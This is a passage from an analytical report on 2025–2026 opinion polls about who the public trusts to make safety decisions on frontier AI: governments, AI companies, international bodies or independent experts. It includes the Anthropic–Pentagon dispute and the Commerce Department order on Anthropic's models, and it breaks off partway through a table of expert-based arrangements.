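The gaps in the 2025 survey were often larger. Poushter and colleagues found that 61% of Poles who like the EU trusted it to regulate AI, against 17% of those who don't. Among Turks, 57% of those who like the United States trusted it, against 12% of those who dislike it. The link between liking a power and trusting it on AI also holds between countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026), nine in ten Pakistanis view China favorably, and Pakistan is one of the places that trust China most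 as a regulator. In Japan, 11% of adults view China favorably, and a year earlier 7% had trusted it to regulate AI.

A respondent in Karachi can give this kind of answer without knowing anything about Chinese AI law. The answer can still be reasonable, since a government's general conduct is some guide to how it would handle a new technology. But a war, a trade dispute or a change of president could shift these figures even if no AI rules changed. Moira Fagan of Pew made a similar connection, saying that warmer views of China in many middle-income countries probably contribute to trust in its regulation, as quoted in The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

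In most of the countries polled in 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican did so, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Americans who say they trust "the U.S." to regulate AI may mostly mean that they trust the people currently running the country.

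Lower trust among the people most worried about AI, whom a safety regulator would presumably most want to reassure, complicates the case for having national governments make safety decisions. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly concerned about AI were less likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly excited. In Greece, 16% of the concerned group trusted their country to do so, compared with 51% of the excited group.

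### Coordinating or acting alone

A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted May 15 to 18, 2026, asked more directly whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. 51% chose coordination and 49% chose acting independently, a difference within the poll's three-point margin of error.

Voters were tied overall but differed by party. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently, and independents were split 50% to 50%. Age made less difference. Voters over 65 favored coordination by 54% to 45%, and those under 30 were evenly divided.

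Coordination is a weak form of cooperation, since a government can share findings with its allies and adopt similar tests while keeping the final decision. Some of the 51% would surely refuse a treaty that let other countries block an American release, so support for binding international control among these voters is probably below 51%. The other 49% rejected even coordination. This near-even split fits Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which Americans as a whole had no preference between national and international rules.

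In the same poll, 51% of voters said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 54% said so of the technology industry and 39% of state governments. Voters could give this answer for all three, so the industry's three-point lead doesn't mean they would rather have companies in charge. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, and some voters may have meant that companies have a duty to make their products safe, not that they should write the rules.

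A survey by the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between the two. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports answers from 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, about a week after Trump's executive order asked developers for voluntary early access to their models. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the margin of error is 4.2 points. The institute says it does independent research and polling to inform policymakers, the press and the public, but it has a clear leaning. Its *New Polling* promoted its results as proof that Americans overwhelmingly favor "proactive federal oversight".

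| Option with a larger role for government | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | A temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |

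Required review is the closest of these to a frontier safety decision, and voters preferred it almost three to one over the voluntary arrangement Trump had just set up. The demand for legally binding rules is probably the best support in American polling for the argument that governments can enforce what they decide. It is also unusually bipartisan, with 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanting the government to lead on standards.

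None of these questions offered international standards as an alternative to federal ones, though. The less popular options were companies, voluntary arrangements, no rules or a ban. A voter who would most like an international agency to review frontier models would still have picked the government every time. When the institute asked separately about coordinating with allies on standards, 55% supported it and 26% opposed it.

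Excluding the undecided, 68% were in favor, far more than the 51% in the Fox News poll a month earlier. Different samples could explain some of the gap, but the questions also differed. The institute asked about "allies", which rules out China, and voters could support the idea without giving up anything. Fox News asked about other countries in general and offered independence as the alternative. The gap between the parties was also smaller in the institute's poll, at six points compared with roughly 20. Americans seem fairly comfortable working with allies on AI, but they divide when asked to choose between cooperation and independence.

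National control can also mean federal rather than state control, which has lukewarm support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports that 52% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 wanted the federal government to take the lead over state governments. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters would completely bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does.

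### The argument from rivalry with China

When reporters ask why the government hasn't set limits on AI, Trump tends to answer that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. People in the industry raise the same objection to a new federal AI agency, the Washington Examiner reports in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

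In both cases they argue against national rules. If six months of safety testing would let China catch up, it doesn't matter whether Congress or a treaty requires it. The rivalry argument therefore supports a national government that holds the power to restrict frontier AI and is reluctant to use it. Most people who tell pollsters they want federal regulation seem to want the government to use that power, so it would be a mistake to assume they all accept the rivalry argument.

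Competition ranks fairly low when pollsters ask Americans about their priorities for AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats. In an earlier Fox News poll, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), voters had to choose between two approaches. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages the risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

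But the argument is stronger when the trade-off is explicit. A Politico poll from September 2026 found that 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they split over whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to put the American lead first. So a sizable part of the public accepts that the danger is real but doesn't want to risk the country's position to reduce it. Similarly, RAND found that people more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to want the US government to run the systems.

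People who make this argument also tend to assume that the United States has a lead to protect, but few Americans are sure that it does. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* gives Pew's figures from June 2026: 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third didn't know. If Lundgren and Tallberg are right that leaders give up more by accepting common rules, falling behind ought to make those rules more attractive, but it could just as easily make people want to catch up first. Americans who doubt that China would share control can also point to the Chinese public's own preference for national rules. Only an experiment can show whether talk of a race changes anyone's mind, since the people who worry about China may have distrusted international bodies all along.

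### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

Americans are asking their government to act but have little confidence in it, which is the main objection to reading these polls as support for national control. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, 2026, two-thirds said US government policy certainly or probably will not make sure AI is used in appropriate ways. Majorities of every age group and education level agreed, as did Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

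That same week, 77% of voters in the Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In an earlier poll by the same two firms, conducted in January 2026 and reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. If opinion didn't move much between January and May, at least 40% of voters (77 + 63 − 100) think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI and also doubt that it can do it well. The true share is probably higher, since 40% is the smallest possible overlap.

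Other surveys suggest that doubt about the government's regulation of AI is real and unusually strong in the United States. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults found that 67% don't trust the government to regulate AI, compared with 59% who distrust companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In an international comparison summarized by ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, 31% of American respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81%, in Singapore.

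People can reasonably want regulation without having confidence in the regulator. In most of these questions, the alternative is to leave the matter to companies or have no rules, and a weak regulator may look better than either. Doubts about current policy can even be a reason to want more regulation. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, and a person who thinks so would naturally predict that current policy won't work.

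It matters whether people think the government is unwilling or unable to regulate AI, because elections can fix unwillingness. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October 2026 gives some support to the view that people think it is unwilling. In the poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans backed stricter regulation, while 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said so of Congress. On this reading, voters want national control and are unhappy with the people exercising it.

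But the CBS question was about what policy *will* do, and the Fox News one in January was about the government's *ability*. Fox News reports that doubts about ability have been largely consistent since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so the change of administration apparently left total confidence about where it was. The partisan makeup of the doubters may well have changed, since confidence in January 2026 was highest among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, at 57%. The power to vote a government out is also less reassuring if people don't expect the other party to do better, and not many Americans do. Few respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, even though 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

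Many voters would prefer a regulator at some distance from whoever is in office. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Such an agency would be national and could have full enforcement powers. But the more it was insulated from the president and Congress, the harder it would be for voters to remove its decision-makers, and being able to remove them was one of the main reasons for preferring a national government to an international body.

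## The evidence that people accept decisions by AI companies

In February and March 2026, the US government tried to make an AI company drop two limits on how the military could use its models. When pollsters asked Americans to choose a side, more chose the company than the government. This is the best evidence that people accept developer-led control, although Americans prefer government-led safety standards to company-led ones by more than two to one.

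People who want companies to decide argue that developers know their own systems best. The engineers who trained a model have watched it fail and know which safeguards are weak, while an official mostly sees what the company chooses to show. Companies can also act fastest. Anthropic didn't have to wait for a law or a regulator's decision when it restricted Mythos to vetted partners in April. And a company can refuse a use that a government wants. If the government itself wants to do something dangerous with a model, a government regulator may not offer much protection.

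Few Americans accept the argument that AI companies should lead on safety because they know the most about the technology. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording behind the two-to-one result. Voters read that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies "understand the technology best" and should lead on safety standards, while others want a stronger role for government because the public and national security are at risk. Company-led standards were the choice of 24%, and the share barely differed between Democrats (23%), Republicans (25%) and independents (25%). In another question, 20% wanted the government to rely mostly on companies' own tests and step in mainly after something went wrong, while 68% wanted a formal review before wide release.

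The argument about refusing a government did far better once Americans had seen a company do it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a January speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and the military was already using its Claude models in classified work. But Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human's approval.

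Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that military officials at the meeting threatened to cancel the contract, name Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain wider use of its products without its consent. The company had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to agree. Amodei pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

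He refused on February 26. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), his reasons were that current AI is too unreliable to power robotic weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's best-known AI project, called the two limits reasonable and agreed that such models weren't ready for fully autonomous weapons.

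The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in either use. It wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. If both sides meant what they said, they mainly disagreed about who should have the final say. The dispute would have been a good test of attitudes to company control if pollsters had described it that way.

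President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* notes that the government normally uses this label for foreign threats. Anthropic sued on March 9, and its two cases went to different courts.

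Anthropic won one challenge and lost the other. On August 27 a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which deals with sabotage by an "adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also thought the law required no hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

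On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending two days later. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Neither ruling requires Anthropic to drop its limits, so the company can keep them but loses military business if it does.

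### What pollsters asked about the dispute

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, on February 25, the day after Hegseth and Amodei met. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% said private technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. When asked to choose, 53% would let AI companies restrict the use of their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29% would require companies to give the military full access.

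Among Americans aware of the dispute, 50% viewed penalizing Anthropic as government overreach and 35% thought a penalty necessary for national security. ITIF's announcement also wrongly gives the 50% as a share of all Americans. Morning Consult lists 47% and 29% as well without stating a base, and these are probably the results for all adults. The two sets of results differ little, but 56% of adults had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard a lot. When the poll was taken, Anthropic had not yet publicly refused and Hegseth had not yet imposed the designation, so respondents were judging a threatened penalty.

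Change Research interviewed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, after the designation. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), voters first considered an unnamed AI company that does not want the US military to use its software for certain purposes:

- 42% said the company should have the right to decide, "regardless of what the military wants"
- 23% said the company and the military should work out a compromise
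- 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology, with or without the company's agreement

The remaining 18% or so gave another answer or had no opinion. Women (48%) were more likely than men (36%) to say the company should decide.

Change Research then described the actual dispute to voters, saying that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse and that Hegseth thinks AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. Anthropic's side drew 47% of voters, while 31% sided with Hegseth and the Pentagon and 21% were unsure. The phrase "to prevent misuse" flatters Anthropic, and "without conditions" makes the government sound unreasonable, so neutral wording might have produced a smaller lead. Still, voters from military families also favored Anthropic, by 44% to 35%.

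Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters a narrower question from March 6 to 8, which was whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to give it "unrestricted access" to their technology for military operations. Voters opposed this by 53% to 39%, and they opposed access for analyzing citizens' personal data by 66% to 29%. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless surveillance, sponsored the poll and announced the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). The questions were still fairly even-handed, because each gave the government's reason for wanting access and then the companies' objection.

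On the same three days, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if an AI company refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The government should negotiate limits or safeguards, said 41%, while 12% said it should require the company to allow those uses, 16% said it should ban the company from doing business in the United States, and 31% were unsure.

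This poll is weaker evidence for company control than it looks. Respondents could not choose an answer saying that the government should simply accept the refusal, and negotiation could lead to much looser limits than the company's. The 16% are also hard to interpret, since people may favor a ban because they are angry at the company's defiance or because they dislike AI companies in general. The poll's sponsor had also taken a position on the dispute. Rocco (2026) notes in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that the group's president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

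Some people also seem to have acted on their sympathies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reports that Claude passed ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time. But people who download AI apps are not typical of the public, and three months later only about half of American adults had heard of Claude.

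### Why people took the company's side

A person could side with Anthropic because they think companies should decide how their products are used, because they agree with the two limits, or because the demand came from the Trump administration. The polls contain evidence for all three reasons, but only the first supports developer-led control.

The limits were popular. In ITIF's poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track Americans' communications and movements. But opinion of surveillance depends on how it is described. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that adults split 45% to 44% on military use of AI in surveillance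 "for security purposes", a phrase that doesn't mention Americans as the targets.

Republicans' answers to the two Data for Progress questions depended heavily on how the government would use its access. Both questions were about the power to compel unrestricted access, and the same voters answered both. Republicans supported that power for military operations, by 55% to 36%, but opposed it for analyzing citizens' data, by 52% to 40%. If they had been judging only whether a company may refuse the government, their answers should have been about the same. Democrats opposed the power by large margins for both uses.

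However, people can support the limits without wanting companies to set them. In ITIF's poll, 81% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats said that a human must make the final decision on lethal force, but only 43% of Republicans would let companies ban uses such as autonomous weapons. At least 38% of Republicans (81 + 57 − 100) therefore wanted human control but did not choose to let companies insist on it. They may have trusted the military to keep humans in charge, or thought that Congress should write the rule. ITIF's Daniel Castro argues for legislation because he considers standoffs between the Pentagon and individual firms a poor way to settle military policy. Some of Change Research's respondents said much the same.

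Party loyalty clearly affected the answers. The table shows the share of each party that gave the answer more favorable to the companies.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits (ITIF) | 67% | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| Companies may restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons (ITIF) | 53% | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Government should not compel access to analyze citizens' data (Data for Progress) | 66% | 74% | 52% | 22 |
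| Government should not use emergency laws to force companies to comply (ITIF) | 45% | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Government should not compel access for military operations (Data for Progress) | 53% | 67% | 36% | 31 |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 47% | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The gap is smallest when the question is about a general responsibility and largest when it names Trump's defense secretary. It may have grown partly because Trump publicly turned against Anthropic between the first poll and the last. But that can't explain the differences within ITIF's poll, whose respondents all answered on one day. Nearly two-thirds of Republicans first agreed that companies should set limits, but many no longer did when the alternative was full access for the military.

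Independents, who have less reason to defend either party, sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%, which suggests that more than Democratic loyalty was involved. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, however, 60% of independents disapproved of Trump's performance, so many of them may also have sided with Anthropic because they opposed him. Polling people about a Democratic president who made the same demand of a company would test this explanation.

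Change Research's question about an unnamed company is probably the best evidence of public support for company control itself, since it mentioned neither Hegseth nor the two limits. In response, 42% said the company should decide and 17% favored the military. But people can believe that a seller may turn down a customer, as a printer might decline to print a leaflet, without having much confidence in the seller. Opponents in the same survey also argued about what sellers may do. One said a supplier with a government contract can't dictate how its product is used, any more than a fork maker can forbid people to eat right-handed.

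When ITIF's respondents were asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military.

### Refusing a use and approving a release

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, it made two dangerous uses of its models less likely. But a company in charge of safety decisions can also make danger more likely by releasing a model that others think is too risky, and people who support its right to refuse a demand may not support its right to release such a model.

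Suppose a risky use or release can go ahead only if both the company and the government agree. The company can then stop the government from building autonomous weapons with its model, and the government can stop the company from releasing a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. A person whose main concern is safety would want both to have this veto, because one of these safeguards would be lost if either decided alone.

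Americans seem to support both letting AI companies refuse the military and letting the government stop AI companies' releases. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), and 81% said the federal government should be able to stop a company from releasing an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". In February, 53% would have let a company refuse the military, so if opinion among adults was stable between February and June, at least 34% (53 + 81 − 100) hold both views. The 81% is probably somewhat inflated, because respondents couldn't say they were unsure and the wording assumed that someone had already found a risk. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows that support barely differed by party, with 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans in favor.

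Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Few people chose the companies even though the question gave a reason to choose them, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and no reason to choose the government.

In March, Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%. But in June, with Trump still president, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say on safety. So most of the Democrats' support for Anthropic in March can't have been support for company control over safety in general. Read literally, Verasight's question also covers cases where the government wants fewer limits than the company does, as in the Pentagon dispute. But respondents were more likely thinking of a government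 trying to restrain a company, since that was in the news that week.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared foreign militaries would use the models and believed users could get around one of Fable's safeguards. It also reports Anthropic's reply that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let some American companies have Mythos.

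This time the company wanted to proceed and the government wanted to stop it, the reverse of February. The episode also complicates the claim that developers know their systems best. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed concerns Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. Outsiders can find problems that a developer has missed or dismissed, and a developer with a product on the market has a reason to dismiss them. But officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the flaw, so their handling of the case does little to support government control.

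When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic, while most (56%) said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, and Verasight reports that Democrats also trusted it more than the company. Anthropic itself said in its response to the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

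The same distinction appeared in March, when Change Research found plurality support for the company's right to refuse and Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about regulation. Of those voters, 43% thought the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation, and 33% thought it was strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Republicans (48%) were slightly more likely than Democrats (42%) to see lightly regulated companies as the bigger risk, although they were much less likely to side with Anthropic.

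CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September survey of 2,051 adults that Americans tend not to expect companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves, and want companies and government to share responsibility for managing it. That helps explain why 54% of voters in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility. There is even less evidence of support for company control outside the United States, though Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

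### How people read the companies' motives

On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's order, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research. People might trust companies with more of the decisions if they thought the companies made such proposals out of concern for the public.

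Most don't think so. Verasight told its respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry and asked which description best reflected their view:

| View of the companies' proposals | Share |
|---|---|
| Mainly designed to protect the public | 9% |
| Mainly designed to benefit the companies, by favoring established players and blocking competition | 43% |
| Motivated equally by public interest and self-interest | 15% |
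| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% |

Among the two-thirds who gave a view, about 64% (43 ÷ 67) thought the proposals mainly served the companies. This view was most common among adults under 30, at 53%, compared with 39% of those over 65. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to want the government to have the final say in safety disputes (58%).

The question named no company or proposal, so the answers may mostly reflect a general view of big business. The option about self-interest also plausibly explained how regulation could help the companies, so people who had never thought about it may have chosen that option. But the suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor and so may profit from a rule that also makes the public safer.

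People who doubt the companies' motives often still support what they propose. In the same survey, 89% supported requiring independent third-party evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment, which is close to what Amodei had asked for. Since 43% thought the industry's proposals were mainly self-serving, at least 32% of adults (43 + 89 − 100) held that view and still supported this kind of review.

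Verasight did not ask people why they thought Anthropic had refused the Pentagon. Refusing put a $200 million contract at risk, so the public may have found it more sincere than a call for regulation that could hurt competitors. That would be another reason a company can win public support by turning down a powerful customer but lose it by asking to judge the safety of its own products.

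## The evidence that people prefer independent experts, or trust no one

A company that judges the safety of its own model has a financial stake in the result. People who want independent experts to judge instead tend to think that governments have conflicts of interest too. The US government buys AI for its military, wants to stay ahead of China and faces elections every two years. On this view, the judge should be someone who gains nothing from either answer.

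Some people also distrust the government because they doubt its competence. In a July 2024 survey by Fathom (2024), an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, 57% of voters didn't trust the government to regulate AI properly. Their concerns included a lack of expertise (83%) and slow policymakers (79%).

When American polls include independent experts as an option, the experts usually come first. The polls are less clear about what people want these experts to do and whether their decisions would be binding.

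### How far ahead the experts are

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed recent ranking. Navigator, a progressive polling group, surveyed Americans from October 1 to 5 and had them pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

- 48% picked independent experts outside the government and the AI industry
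- 33% picked a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration
- 21% picked AI companies
- 21% picked an international organization, such as one run by the United Nations
- 17% trusted none of the people and institutions on the list

The experts led by 15 points, but slightly fewer than half of respondents (48%) picked them as one of their three choices. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list, so about 35% trusted someone but didn't pick the experts.

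Most Americans (66%) support more regulation, including 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. These figures don't measure whether the parties agree on who should regulate. A Democrat may want experts to do it because Trump runs the federal government, while a Republican may want them because they distrust federal agencies under any president.

Navigator's list also helps explain why international scientific organizations came first in the Future of Life Institute's survey. It offered experts with no mention of other countries, and an international organization with no mention of scientists. Respondents picked the experts more than twice as often, so the word "scientific" probably explains more of the earlier result than "international" does. However, the international option mentioned the United Nations, which may have put some people off.

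Experts also came first in Fathom's latest survey. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% who trust tech companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Fathom surveyed 2,036 people online in January and February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it advocates a formal role for outside experts in overseeing AI, a position this result supports.

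The surveys agree about trust in experts but differ widely about trust in companies. Anthropic's survey found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov polled 51,993 people aged 16 and over for that survey in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Fathom's figure for "tech companies" is 61%, four times as high. Its shares add up to 220%, so respondents could evidently express trust in several institutions at once. The term "tech companies" may also have made them think of phone makers.

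### Outside standards and the pace of development

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. The question asked about independent standards, not independent people. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Interviewing ended on September 27, two days before AI executives signed their voluntary accord with Trump, so the answers don't measure opinion of it. But the accord relies on companies to choose to arrange outside assessments, while most respondents supported a requirement.

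Trust in the leaders of AI companies was very low, with 45% of adults having none at all, 29% "not so much", 21% some and 3% a lot. But distrust can't be the only reason people want outside standards. Since 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders and only 14% did not support the standards, at least 10% of adults trusted the leaders and still wanted the standards.

It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind when asked about "the leaders of AI companies." In the same October survey that asked about regulators, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 65% with OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are much better known, and majorities view both unfavorably. Some of the distrust of AI leaders may therefore be dislike of Musk and Zuckerberg.

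Quinnipiac then offered four positions on what American AI companies should do. The shares for the last two come from the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

| What AI companies should do | Share |
|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Slow down for the same purpose | 47% |
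| Keep the current pace | 14% |
| Speed up | 5% |

This question is closer to a frontier safety decision than most poll questions because it asks whether companies should keep building powerful systems. In total, 77% wanted them to slow down or stop. But the question doesn't specify who would evaluate the systems. That matters most under the first option, where whoever declares the evaluation finished also decides when development resumes. Developers who evaluated their own systems could end the stop within a week.

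### People who trust nobody

Some Americans reject every option they are offered. "None of the above" was the most common answer in RAND's survey, which listed neither scientists nor nonprofits. Navigator's survey included independent experts, and only 17% rejected the whole list. Some people who chose "none of the above" in RAND's survey may have wanted an option it didn't list, but Navigator also gave respondents three picks, which made it easier to name somebody.

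More people decline to choose when the options are political parties. Navigator Research found that 32% of Americans trust Democrats more on AI and 23% trust Trump and Republicans more, while 44% trust neither or aren't sure. Only 26% gave one of those last two answers on jobs and the economy, and 20% on immigration. People have had decades to decide which party they prefer on those issues, so part of the 44% is probably due to unfamiliarity with AI. As voters learn more about AI, some may adopt their party's position.

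People who really distrust everyone still have to live under some arrangement, and they have most reason to want one that doesn't rely on any single party's word. For example, a model could require approval from both an outside evaluator and a regulator, with the test results open for anyone to check. The surveys that record their distrust don't cover such arrangements.

### Older evidence from eleven countries

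Outside the United States, the main evidence predates the current debate about frontier AI. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and "between 2024 and 2025" in another. Majorities in all eleven countries favored an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content). Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

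It is easy to support a new independent authority when the question mentions no alternative and no cost, so the survey's other question about governance is more informative. It asked at what level institutions should govern AI. About as many people favored the national level as favored a level above it, and the second group was divided between bodies such as the EU and global ones such as the UN. The publics that wanted an independent authority therefore disagreed about whether it should be national or international. They seem to have thought that either kind could be independent.

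Respondents may also have wanted the authority for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophic risk. They favored strict regulation of workplace AI most when it destroyed jobs without raising profits, and least when it also created new jobs. Someone with those priorities might want an authority to protect employment and have no opinion about whether a frontier model is safe to release.

### Who would appoint the experts, and who would obey them

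"Independent" can mean independent of the companies' money, of the government, or of the party in power. Navigator's wording covers the first two. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll that MediaPost reported, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency, and they were presumably thinking of the third. Many people don't insist on excluding the industry. In 2024, Fathom found that 65% of voters would trust a public-private coalition that includes companies, more than would trust any other option.

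Several existing or proposed arrangements could honestly claim to rely on independent experts:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts | Who acts on their findings |
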